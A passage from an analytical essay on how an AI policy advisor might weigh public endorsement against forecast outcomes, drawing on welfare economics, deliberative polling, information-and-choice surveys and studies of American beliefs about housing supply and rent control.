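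Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Everyone knows that the bridge will bring convenience and end the traditions, but one group wants only the convenience and the other wants only the traditions to end. This extension is harder to accept, because legislatures often pass laws that members support for different reasons, and if no one is mistaken, everyone gets what they expected. The case for the outcome objective depends only on the version about false beliefs.

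Mongin also distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. A vote can make a decision legitimate even when the voters' reasons are bad. An advisor can therefore, without denying residents' right to pass a rent cap, tell them that it won't do what they expect.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

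The duellists disagree with each other, but the tenants, home-seekers and owners in the invented town all hold the same false belief about the cap, and only the advisor disagrees. Their support isn't spurious in Mongin's sense, so the strongest argument from welfare economics doesn't apply to the case that matters most for an AI policy advisor.

Averaging beliefs doesn't help here, because the weights add up to 1 and society must therefore share any belief that all its members share. So it must expect the cap to bring a net gain of $560,000 a year, whatever the advisor forecasts. More generally, a true weighted average can't lie outside the range of the beliefs being averaged. If residents put the chance that a cap will shrink the supply of flats at between 5% and 30%, an advisor can't use the theorem to justify acting on 80%.

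The town could count the advisor as one more member of society. The forecast shows a net loss of $515,000, but averaging would still favour the cap until the forecast had about 52% of the total weight. One voice among hundreds of households would have that much weight only if the town chose to trust it more than everyone else combined, and the theorem doesn't justify that choice.

Even so, the right belief sometimes lies outside the range of people's individual beliefs. Mongin shows this with an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then tell an observer how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%. If both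 answer 10%, the average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

An advisor that pools scattered information may be in the observer's position. Each landlord knows whether they would sell under a cap, but no resident knows what all the landlords would do. But the observer's justification is the reasoning, which anyone could follow. The two people would change their minds too if they heard each other's answers.

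Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, remove the restriction on society's beliefs by applying the Pareto principle only to choices on which people almost agree about the probabilities. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's weather can agree that the fifth decimal place of the temperature is about as likely to be odd as even. This narrower principle is enough to make society's welfare a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it lets society hold any beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante treat what to believe as a question about knowledge and how to weigh people's welfare as a question of ethics, and they see no reason to settle both with one theorem. Their result suits the outcome objective better than averaging does because it lets an advisor use its own forecast, though it doesn't show that the forecast deserves trust.

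If several sources do deserve trust, the advisor still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a policy is worthwhile only if a certain event is more than 80% likely, and one expert puts the chance at 99% and another at 50%. The ordinary average is 74.5%, so the advisor should recommend against the policy. A geometric average multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square roots, and rescales them to add up to 100%. This gives about 91%, so the advisor should recommend the policy. Mudekereza (2026) argues in *Belief Aggregation Under Costly Information* that the right rule depends on how people acquired their beliefs, and that using the wrong one can reverse the ranking of policies.

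### When no one knows whose belief is right

Because an advisor's forecast may be wrong too, some economists have looked for criteria that don't require anyone to know the true probabilities. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe is 90% sure that a pillow has a natural filling, and Bob thinks the chance is only 10%. They bet $100, but settling the bet means cutting the pillow open, and the winner must pay $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but together they are certain to lose $50.

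Brunnermeier and colleagues treat every weighted average of people's beliefs as reasonable. One option is "belief-neutral superior" to another if total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. If Joe's and Bob's welfare count equally, not betting is superior to betting. A planner who uses this criterion must be sure that someone's beliefs are distorted but needn't know whose.

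The criterion often fails to rank the options. Suppose Bob thinks the pillow is 90% likely to be poisonous, and getting rid of a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. The bet then has a total expected loss of $35 under Joe's beliefs and a total expected gain of $85 under Bob's. The rent cap is a similar case if the advisor's forecast counts as a reasonable belief, because the cap brings a net gain under the residents' belief and a net loss under the forecast. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend not intervening in the market in such cases, which here means no cap. But that recommendation is a default rather than a conclusion from the forecast, and it is less clear what it implies for a town that already has a cap. If only the residents' belief counts, the criterion ranks the cap above leaving rents alone. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can miss errors that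 everyone shares unless the planner considers a wider set of beliefs.

The case for recommending what is expected to work best is stronger when people agree on the overall facts but are wrong about themselves. As a made-up example, suppose 100 drivers know that one of them will crash this year, but each is sure it will be someone else. Wearing a seat belt costs each driver $5 a year in discomfort and saves $1,000 in a crash. Drivers who think only of themselves won't wear one, and they will oppose a law that makes them. But every driver's beliefs imply that the law would save $1,000 at a total cost of $500. An advisor could therefore recommend the law without using its own forecast, even though all 100 drivers oppose it. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest this kind of reasoning for seat-belt laws and for rules that require banks to hold capital against losses.

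The no-betting Pareto condition of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler is more cautious. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The oil bet fails because Ann and Bill can't both gain under the same belief. An investment can pass even when the parties disagree. Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 30% but is willing to risk $1 million for a half share of a $10 million profit. Both would want the deal under either belief.

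This condition can only withdraw support from changes that everyone affected wants, so it doesn't apply to the rent cap, which the owners oppose. Suppose the town wins the owners over by having each tenant and home-seeker pay $550 a year, which is enough to give each owner $2,200. Everyone now gains under the town's belief. The condition requires a single belief under which everyone gains, so the cap passes, although the town still loses $515,000 a year under the forecast. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler designed the condition mainly for trades between willing parties. For decisions that a country has to make as a group, such as those on nuclear power or war, they point to the earlier theorem, in which society averages people's beliefs and utilities.

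Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, considers a planner who fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted and is no better informed than anyone else. The planner gives each policy f a pessimistic score:

V(f) = the lowest value, over all probabilities p, of [expected welfare of f under p + λ × distance from p to the nearest plausible belief]

In effect, an imaginary opponent chooses the probabilities that make the policy look worst, subject to a penalty for straying from beliefs that the planner considers plausible. A smaller λ means a lighter penalty and a more cautious planner. The planner treats as plausible whichever of people's beliefs, or averages of them, make the best available policy score highest. Mudekereza proves that, under fairly mild conditions, this planner always adopts one person's belief rather than an average.

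This rule favours the residents in the invented town. Suppose the planner may adopt either the residents' belief or the advisor's forecast, and each side is certain that it is right. The best policy under the residents' belief is the cap, which is worth $560,000 a year, while the best policy under the forecast is to leave rents alone, which is worth nothing extra. The planner adopts the residents' belief because it implies a larger gain, and so recommends the cap. But implying a larger gain doesn't make a belief more likely to be true. An advisor needs evidence that its forecasts are more accurate to go against a belief that the whole public shares, and none of these criteria can supply that evidence.

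### Whose outcomes count, and by what measure

Even with a perfect forecast, someone has to decide which outcomes count as good before an advisor can know what to recommend. Income is the simplest measure. Suppose a policy raises one household's income from $200,000 to $203,000 and lowers another's from $20,000 to $19,000. Total income rises by $2,000. But economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less to people who have more. If a dollar matters ten times as much to the poorer household, that household's $1,000 loss outweighs the richer household's $3,000 gain by more than three to one.

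Income also misses much of what people care about. A tenant who no longer fears a rent increase may be happier even if they save very little. An advisor could instead use reported wellbeing, such as how satisfied people say they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. This might capture the tenant's relief, but the advisor would have to assume that one person's 7 means the same as another's. The advisor can't simply use people's preferences as the measure either, because, as Mongin points out, a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for them overall.

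The result can also depend on how much weight the planner gives each person. If the planner in the pillow example cares much more about Joe than about Bob, the bet looks good under Joe's belief, and the planner can no longer rule it out by adding up welfare. Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for a transfer that would leave both men better off than the bet would. Under Joe's belief, both would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow intact. Similarly, under the forecast, the yearly payment of $800 to each sitting tenant leaves every household better off than the cap would. But if the town won't make the payment, the advisor must again weigh one household's dollar against another's.

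An advisor must also decide whether to count people who have no vote. Even Burke's "one nation" leaves out foreigners and people not yet born. Suppose the 250 home-seekers in the example live outside the town. If the advisor counts only residents, the tenants gain $385,000 and the owners lose $400,000, so the cap's net loss falls from $515,000 to $15,000. The cap then comes out ahead if a tenant's dollar is worth 4% more than an owner's. The forecast of the cap's effects is the same either way. An advisor with the outcome objective can include outsiders, whom a poll of the town's voters would leave out.

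The public could choose the measure and the weights and leave only the forecast to the advisor. This would fit the separation of ethics from knowledge that Pivato and Tchouante propose, though the advisor's aims would then depend on public endorsement. If no one chooses the measure and weights, the model's training will set them by default, and the experiment with language-model trustees gives some reason to expect that recommendations would then lean towards the model's own opinions. At a minimum, the advisor should state its weights and show officials how much those weights would have to change to alter its recommendation.

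## The case for informing people first and then asking them

On the hybrid view, a recommendation should rely on people for what they want and on evidence for what a policy will do. Tenants know better than any advisor how much they would mind moving house, but a good forecaster knows better than they do how landlords will respond to a rent cap. An advisor should therefore give people the relevant facts and recommend what they then approve of (informed endorsement).

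Informing people before asking them avoids a weakness of each of the other views. An advisor that recommends what people currently approve of passes on their mistakes. One that recommends what is expected to work best has to decide how much each outcome matters, using weights that perhaps no one in the town chose. Informed residents correct their mistakes and apply their own weights.

Informing people also makes it easier to tell their beliefs from their values. The resident who voted against the $10 flood levy, for example, may have thought a flood unlikely or had little to lose. Once they accept that the chance of a flood is 10%, they should support the levy only if a flood would cost them more than $100, so we can learn something about what they value from their vote. Conflicts of interest remain, however, since 55% of the invented town would still want the rent cap after accepting the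 forecast.

### Four versions of the idea

John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up people's utilities, distinguished in 1977 between the preferences people show and their true preferences. True preferences are those a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He wanted social welfare to depend on true preferences, leaving out those that come from antisocial motives such as envy and malice.

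Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, applied a similar idea to a future superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but his "volition" is for box B because the diamond is there. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, as long as their wishes agreed. He also distinguished volitions by how far they are from the present person. Fred's is close, because he would accept box B as soon as someone explained. A person might not recognise a more distant volition as their own.

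The political philosopher Thomas Christiano would have actual citizens, rather than idealised ones, choose society's aims and how to trade them off, while experts and officials work out the means. In his view, citizens needn't master the economics of housing, but they need good reason to trust that the experts are pursuing the aims they chose.

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a stricter division. Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and people bet on which policies will raise it. A proposal becomes law if market prices clearly imply that it would raise expected welfare. Suppose a country is considering a rent cap. Traders bet on future welfare in two markets, one that cancels all bets if the cap fails and one that cancels them if it passes. If prices imply a welfare score of 97 with the cap and 99 without it, the country rejects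 the cap.

Hanson argues that such markets discourage people who know little from betting, because they lose money, and reward anyone who corrects a mistaken price. Racetrack odds have beaten racetrack experts, and betting markets at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. But these markets predict what will happen if a policy passes, which may differ from what the policy will cause. If countries pass rent caps mainly during housing crises, traders may expect low welfare after a cap even if the cap does no harm.

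Futarchy also involves asking people very little. They help choose the measure through their representatives but never say whether they approve of a policy that scores well on it. Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, lets the measure count some actions as good or bad in themselves. That would leave room for objections of principle, but someone would have to think of them before the market recommended the policy.

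### Four designs

Other designs ask people about the policies themselves, or try to predict what they would say.

| Design | Who supplies the facts | Who judges | Where the AI sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | Authors of a briefing and competing experts | A random sample of the public, after discussion | It moderates online discussions |
| Information and choice questionnaire | Experts, under the eye of a committee | A representative sample, each person alone | It had no role in the Dutch studies, but could help to draft the information |
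| Statistical estimate | No one informs the public | No one; a model predicts informed opinion | The model stands in for the public |
| Machine advisors | Several language models | Elected representatives, by vote | It advises before the debate |

### The deliberative poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. The organisers poll a random sample of the public, then invite them to spend a weekend on the issue. They send participants a balanced briefing, which they also publish. Participants discuss it in small groups with trained moderators, agree on questions for competing experts and politicians, and then answer the original poll again. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have done this more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and the changes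 in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if it had the same opportunity.

*People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an online poll in November 2025 in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed how AI agents should behave. In the lab's online polls, an AI-assisted platform moderates video discussions in groups of ten, according to Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy. Because Meta, Microsoft and four other companies collaborated on the November poll, the organisers had academics and non-profit groups vet the briefing for balance and accuracy.

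An AI policy advisor could also write the briefing or answer participants' questions, but it would then have far more influence over their conclusions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose checking that influence by comparing how people's views change after conversations with a model to how they changed in deliberative polls on the same proposals. They tested six models on 65 proposals with 4,088 Americans. The models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had but, unlike the polls, didn't bring people's views closer together. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, because a model could produce similar changes by quite different means.

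### The information and choice questionnaire

Collecting a few hundred opinions through a weekend of discussion is expensive. Neijens, de Ridder and Saris (1992), in *An instrument for collecting informed opinions*, describe a survey that informs people at home instead. They designed it for a national debate on nuclear power that the Dutch government had started. A steering committee with members from opposing sides consulted interested groups, held public hearings and settled the final wording of the information.

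In May 1983, interviewers left booklets with 1,574 people. The booklet described six options for electricity, including more gas, more coal, nuclear power and conservation. Respondents had to choose three, and any three would supply enough energy. A card for each option listed six to nine consequences. Where experts disagreed, the card gave their competing views and explained the disagreement on the back.

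Respondents marked each consequence as unimportant, an advantage or a disadvantage. They rated the size of each advantage or disadvantage with a number, where 400 meant neither great nor small. Then they added up the advantages and disadvantages of each option and made their choice, which did not have to follow the totals.

Neijens and colleagues checked how often people chose the three options that they themselves had rated best:

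| What respondents did before choosing | Share whose choice matched their ratings |
|---|---|
| Received no information | 37% |
| Read the information | 48% |
| Read it and rated each consequence | 57% |
| Read it, rated each consequence and added up the ratings | 68% |

Reading the facts accounted for only about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from helping people use them. An advisor that just attaches a fact sheet to a poll would miss much of the benefit. But a choice that matches people's ratings isn't necessarily good, because the ratings depend on what the cards told them.

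The Dutch government commissioned a similar survey of 991 people ten years later, and its cards evidently didn't inform everyone equally. *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* (van Knippenberg and Daamen, 1996) reports that 55% of the most educated respondents chose the combination they had rated best, compared with 46% of the least educated. Two months later, the researchers gave some of the respondents the same choice without the information. On average, the least educated changed 1.13 of their two choices and the most educated changed 0.51.

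Van Knippenberg and Daamen also point out that such surveys measure potential rather than present support for a policy. An official who acts on the results will still face voters who have never seen the information given to respondents.

### The statistical estimate

It is cheaper still to inform no one and estimate what people would think if they knew more. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections in 1996, and Scott Althaus applied a similar method to opinions on policy. The researcher starts with a survey that records people's opinions and characteristics, such as age, income and education, along with their answers to a short quiz on politics. A model is then fitted to the answers, for example:

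Probability that person i supports the policy = F(α + βxᵢ + kᵢ(γ + δxᵢ))

Here xᵢ stands for the person's characteristics and kᵢ for their quiz score, from 0 to 1. F turns the total into a probability, and the researcher estimates α, β, γ and δ from the survey data. δ lets knowledge affect groups differently. It might, for example, make tenants less keen on a rent cap and owners keener. The researcher then sets every kᵢ to 1, a perfect score, and averages the resulting probabilities.

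Suppose 80% of a town's renters do badly on the quiz, and 90% of those support a rent cap. Of the 20% who do well, 60% support it. Actual support among renters is 84%, but if the two groups are otherwise alike, estimated informed support is 60%.

Renters who do well on the quiz may differ from other renters in ways the survey didn't measure. If they also have more savings, for example, the model's estimate of the effect of knowledge will include the effect of savings. The quiz may also test the wrong knowledge. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that people who know a lot about politics in general often lack the facts that bear on a particular policy. If even the top scorers have never considered how landlords respond to a rent cap, the model's estimate of "informed" opinion won't take that response into account.

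*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) nonetheless proposes giving such a model a formal role in elections. Everyone would vote, and the model would adjust the votes to show what the public would have preferred if informed. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* offers British voters an online tool that estimates how they would vote if informed, and reassures them that they needn't inform themselves.

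### Language models as advisors to an assembly

In *Machine Advisors* (2024), Petr Špecián, a philosopher in Prague, proposes that language models replace human experts as advisors to elected assemblies. He imagines several hundred representatives who have to settle a complex issue. They consult the models, debate and then take a majority vote. The models take part only in the consultation.

Špecián's case for the models is mainly practical. Experts have little time, know narrow fields and often struggle to explain them to outsiders. A representative could question a model for as long as they liked, in ordinary language and across several disciplines. Each representative would also do this separately, so they could form a view before hearing what the rest of their party thought.

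Models also make things up, but Špecián worries more about the values that shape their advice. To be useful, an advisor has to choose which points to include and which of those to emphasise, so it can mislead without saying anything false. If the company that built the model has shaped those choices, it has imposed its values on the assembly. Debate gives other members a chance to expose those values.

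The vote is a further safeguard, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If each of 301 representatives has a 60% chance of favouring the better policy, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if they all follow the same model, and it is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time.

Špecián therefore suggests using several models, built on different data, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six models from six companies changed people's views. This is a reason not to count six similar answers as six independent opinions, though it doesn't prove that the models share errors.

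Following the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, Špecián also recommends that advice come with a dissenting opinion, a safeguard that relies less on differences between models. An assembly could have one model attack another's recommendation, or its own, and state which assumptions and trade-offs the recommendation depends on. He wants democratic bodies, rather than companies, to set the rules for training AI advisors.

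### Informing people and simulating them

An AI advisor could replace the deliberative poll with a simulation in which language models play informed residents, debate the rent cap and vote within minutes. This would save a lot of money, but the simulated residents could reject the advisor's forecast only if the advisor allowed it.

The 55% figure for informed endorsement in the invented town assumed that everyone believed the forecast. Suppose the council explains the forecast to all 1,000 households, and 100 of the 250 home-seekers aren't convinced. They keep supporting the cap, so support is 65%. A simulation that defines "informed" as believing the forecast would still report 55%, because it counts 100 people who disagree with the advisor as if they agreed. Those people might be right, perhaps because they know that most local landlords have long contracts and can't sell, which the advisor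 could learn only by talking to them.

The simulation moves further towards the outcome objective if it also makes people less selfish. Harsanyi held that a person's moral preferences are those they would have if they were equally likely to be anyone in society. A resident who believed the forecast and reasoned this way would expect the cap to cost them $515 a year, the town's loss of $515,000 divided by 1,000 households. Every other resident would reach the same figure, so support would fall from 55% to zero. The advisor would then be supplying the beliefs, the measure of gains and the weights, so its "informed endorsement" would be the same as the outcome objective.

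The philosopher Arnon Keren argues in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent* that what an informed public would decide has no authority of its own and is at most evidence about which policy is right. Keren is replying to Fishkin and the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who have both suggested that policy on some scientific questions should follow such a decision. The objection applies even to a real deliberative poll, because only the few hundred participants have been through the process and everyone else's consent is still imagined. Unlike an imagined public, though, the participants can at least tell the organisers that the briefing is wrong.

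Citizens may also have no definite wishes to simulate. Lechterman points out in *The Perfect Politician* that systems which infer citizens' wishes from data assume those wishes exist before people take part in politics. Many theorists of democracy, however, think people form their wishes partly through debate.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares simulated debates with real ones. In 1,320 sessions, groups of five language-model agents discussed 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had also discussed. The agents were about as polite and as ready to give reasons as people are, but their opinions varied only about a third as much. Discussion brought people's opinions closer together but moved the agents' opinions slightly further apart.

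The agents in a group all had the same instructions, which could explain the lack of variety. Flechtner therefore ran a smaller trial, on three topics and two models, with characters based on real participants' survey answers. The agents now disagreed more than real people do. But discussion brought them closer on the underlying considerations and hardly at all on policy, whereas people had converged more on policy. Flechtner concludes that simulated deliberation is a different kind of process from real deliberation, not just a less accurate version of it. Comparing the agents' final votes with those of a real assembly would be a more direct test for an advisor. If the votes reliably matched, advisors could use simulations to identify which questions most deserve a real panel, even if the simulations had no authority of their own.

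### Can anyone supply just the facts?

The main objection to the hybrid view is that facts and values don't separate cleanly. The economist Tyler Cowen made this criticism of futarchy, and it applies to every design in which someone has to choose what to tell people. One card about the rent cap might say that 550 households will save $700 a year, and another that 250 households will lose $2,000 a year. Both are true under the forecast, but a reader who sees only one card may well vote differently depending on which one it is.

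*A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions* (1997) showed that this is a practical problem. Respondents who received different information formed different preferences. This supports the questionnaire, because it shows that people use what they read, but it also shows how much the people who write the questionnaire can influence the answers.

A careful Dutch survey on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground illustrates how hard it is to avoid using that power. For *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies*, de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij (2009) interviewed 14 experts from different institutions and had seven experts check the resulting document. Independent experts agreed on which less important consequences to leave out and judged the final version impartial. The researchers tested it on 23 teenagers with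 little education and 100 ordinary citizens before giving it to 995 people.

Respondents gave the six options average grades between 5.9 and 6.5 out of 10, and few found any of them unacceptable. But all six involved carbon storage, and De Best-Waldhober and colleagues warn that the grades might change if people could compare storage with renewable energy, nuclear power or efficiency. A later survey, *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands*, included such alternatives. People's ratings of the listed consequences explained their overall grades only moderately well. The researchers say this may be because the experts had left out arguments that matter to lay people.

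Even the wording of a single fact can involve a value judgement. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An author who writes that owners "will" sell their flats, rather than "may", has decided for the reader how much evidence is enough. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts can't choose the contents of a briefing from a "view from nowhere".

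No briefing is perfectly neutral, but some are much fairer than others. A forecast that rents will rise by 10% will also prove right or wrong whatever its author's politics. Defenders of the hybrid view therefore try to limit the briefing author's power, for example by letting opposing sides write competing briefs. Tenants' groups would then mention the $700 saving, and landlords would mention the sales. People with no organisation, such as home-seekers from outside the town, may still go unmentioned. Giving each side equal space can also make a fringe view look as credible as a consensus. Van Knippenberg and Daamen's survey reduced this problem by telling respondents that most experts did not expect nuclear power to spread nuclear weapons, but that some did.

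A balanced panel can instead approve a single briefing. The Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice Questionnaire* recommends a committee whose members may disagree about consequences but must agree on which information is relevant. This makes it harder for one side to hide an inconvenient fact. It offers less protection against assumptions that all the members share, and someone still has to appoint the committee.

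An advisor can also publish forecasts that others can check, such as the expected number of flats to let two years after a rent cap, with a range. Critics can then offer rival forecasts before the vote, and everyone can compare all the forecasts with the results afterwards. This separates the prediction from the question of whether the number of flats matters more than the security of sitting tenants, which is a judgement that forecasts can't settle.

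Finally, an advisor can measure how much the choice of facts matters by splitting a panel at random and giving each half a different defensible briefing. If support for the cap is 60% in one half and 45% in the other, the advisor should report both figures instead of presenting either as the public's informed choice.

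## How common and how firm the public's mistaken beliefs are

How often public endorsement conflicts with what is expected to work best depends on how often the public is wrong and whether people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 20% of voters know whether a policy will work and the rest guess at random. The right answer then gets 60% of the vote, so an advisor that recommends what the public endorses gives good advice even though most voters are guessing. But if 70% of the uninformed voters choose the same wrong answer, the right answer gets only 44%.

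### Comparing the public with economists

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that voters' mistakes lean in the same direction. He used a 1996 survey that asked the public and professional economists the same questions about the American economy. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, keener to protect existing jobs, and gloomier about the economy. If the public's mistakes were random, they would largely have cancelled out, and the two groups' average answers would have been similar.

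Economists tend to have high incomes and secure jobs, which might bias their views. To check this, Caplan estimated what the public would think if it had an economist's training but kept its own income, job security and politics. He used the same method that Bartels and Althaus used to estimate informed opinion, and still found large gaps.

The adjustment can't rule out a mistake that the whole profession shares. It also can't separate facts from values when a question mixes them. When asked whether trade agreements are good for the country, an economist may think of total income and a voter of a closed factory, and both may be right about what they have in mind. The comparison is more convincing when the question is about a checkable prediction.

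### Why some mistakes are popular

A gap between economists and the public also doesn't explain why people hold the beliefs they do. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen argued in a 2018 article (reprinted in Boyer 2021, *How People Think about the Economy*) that calling a belief a bias or a fallacy shows how it departs from economic theory but explains very little about how people arrived at it.

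Boyer and Petersen trace these beliefs to the small groups of foragers in which humans evolved. People in such groups had to spot those who took without giving, choose fair partners, settle who owned what, and keep alliances together. Boyer and Petersen think natural selection produced specialised, largely automatic mental systems for these tasks, and that news about a modern economy triggers those systems. For example, when a voter hears that the country is importing more steel, the system that tracks rivalry between groups treats the foreigners' gain as a loss for "us", and a tariff then seems like common sense. People can hold such beliefs without acting on them, so a voter who wants tariffs may still buy imported goods.

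The same person can hold conflicting beliefs about a policy. People see unemployment benefits both as necessary insurance against bad luck and as a reward for laziness. According to Boyer, Petersen's experiments show that people of any party can approve or disapprove of a proposal depending on which intuition the wording brings out. An advisor that relies on a single poll question may therefore be responding to the wording as much as to the public's view.

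Bendixen (2019) objects in *Sense or non-sense* that the theory depends on two contested assumptions: that the mind consists largely of separate specialised systems, and that these are adaptations to the lives of hunter-gatherers. It is also hard to explain why economic beliefs differ so much between people and cultures if everyone has the same systems. Bendixen would give more weight to social learning, such as copying the majority or people with prestige. Another objection is that the theory is hard to test, because several combinations of evolved systems could explain each belief.

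If people learn their economic beliefs from those around them, an AI advisor in Denmark can't assume that Danes make the mistakes that surveys find in the United States, and would have to ask Danes what they believe.

### What Americans believe about housing

The best-documented case is housing. *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) reports three online surveys of American adults in cities and suburbs, run between March 2022 and May 2023 with roughly equal numbers of owners and renters. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, helped fund the work, but the researchers registered their main analyses in advance.

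Respondents read about a building boom that would give their region 10% more homes in five years than it would otherwise have. In some versions the government had lifted restrictions on building, and in others builders had become more productive. They then predicted what would happen to the prices and rents of existing homes in their own city, and answered similar questions about other markets.

| Change in supply | Answer that economists expect | Share who gave it |
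|---|---|---|
| 10% more homes in the region | Existing homes become cheaper | 25–33% |
| Better fertiliser | Grain becomes cheaper | 50–60% |
| Free-trade agreements | Consumer goods become cheaper | 50–60% |
| Schools train more plumbers | Existing plumbers earn less | 50–60% |
| Shortage of new cars | Used cars become dearer | 85% |

Between a third and a half of respondents expected the extra homes to make housing more expensive. Renters and owners made similar predictions, and more than 55% of owners said they would like prices and rents to fall, so wishful thinking by owners doesn't explain the result. The wording doesn't explain it either. In an online appendix, Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2025) report that they varied the cause of the boom and the format of the question, and in all but one format at least 60% of respondents didn't expect prices or rents to fall.

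Used cars are an imperfect comparison with housing. The car question was about a shortage and the housing question was about extra supply, and when inflation is high, people may find it easier to imagine prices rising than falling. The car shortage had also been in the news, after used-car prices jumped by 45%. Fertiliser is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still about 25 percentage points.

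Studies of building booms in several countries support the economists' answer on rents. The effect on house prices is less certain in theory, since a plot may become more valuable once its owner is allowed to build more on it. But respondents were about as sceptical about rents as about house prices, and this uncertainty doesn't justify their answers on rents.

People can learn little from everyday experience about how new housing affects prices. The number of homes in the United States grew by only 0.7% a year between 2008 and 2023, so hardly anyone has lived through a boom like the one in the question. New homes usually cost more than old ones, and developers tend to build where prices are already rising. *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024), an earlier draft based on the same surveys, reports that about 80% of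 respondents thought developers cause prices to rise by building, rather than choosing places where prices are likely to rise.

### Whom people blame and what they want done

Respondents also picked up to three of eleven groups as responsible for high housing costs in their area. They chose developers and landlords most often. They rarely chose homeowners, environmentalists or anti-development activists, whom economists and political scientists more often hold responsible.

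This fits the policies they prefer. In a separate survey, more than 85% backed rent control, limits on property tax, help with down payments, and restrictions on Wall Street firms that buy homes. Respondents gave the least support to cutting developers' costs and allowing more market-rate housing, and thought these policies would do the least to help people find affordable homes. By contrast, when the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of economists whether a rent cap on large apartment buildings would leave middle-income Americans better off, 2% agreed and 74% disagreed.

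The public also cares a lot about rent control. Elmendorf and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of invented political platforms and measured how much each policy affected their choices. Rent control ranked near the top of 39 policies, alongside abortion and the minimum wage, and its supporters cared about it much more than its opponents did. Policies to increase the housing supply had little effect.

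### How firm the beliefs are

Americans' belief that building more homes doesn't lower prices may be less firm than an advisor might assume. About a third of the people who took one survey also took the next, and only about 40% of them gave the same answer both times about the effect of a building boom. Random guessing among the three possible answers would produce 33%. By comparison, 75% to 85% gave the same answer about their party, their ideology and whether they had voted in the last local election.

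Part of this instability arose because the researchers had reworded the housing question between surveys but kept the other economic questions the same. In the third survey, they therefore repeated one question near the end with only trivial changes. Respondents matched their earlier answers about 77% of the time on the other markets and about 64% of the time on the building boom. This gap of about 13 points shrinks to between 8 and 10 without the car question, which people answered very consistently.

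A rough calculation shows how much depends on which test one uses. Suppose a share s of respondents hold a firm belief and always repeat it, while everyone else picks one of the three answers at random. The share who match is then

s + (1 − s)/3

A match rate of 40% implies that 10% of respondents hold a firm belief, and a match rate of 64% implies that 46% do. The changes in wording lower the first estimate, and people's memory of an answer they gave minutes earlier raises the second, so the true share is probably in between.

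Elmendorf and colleagues conclude that scepticism about new supply is mostly what political scientists call a non-attitude, an opinion people make up on the spot to answer a survey question. They looked for a deeper source and found little. Nall and colleagues report that people who see one side's gain as another's loss were barely more sceptical than others. General economic knowledge had the strongest link to scepticism, with a correlation of −0.3 in the third survey, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in answers.

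This fits Gilens's finding that people with good general knowledge often lack the facts about a particular policy, and it further complicates statistical estimates of informed opinion.

Respondents didn't recognise that they were guessing. When Elmendorf and colleagues added a "don't know" option, only about 10% used it on the main housing questions, no more than on most other questions. In the third survey, 60% to 70% of respondents who said they were confident expected the boom to raise prices or rents, compared with about 40% of the rest. An advisor therefore can't identify guesses by asking people how sure they are, and should instead repeat the question some weeks later.

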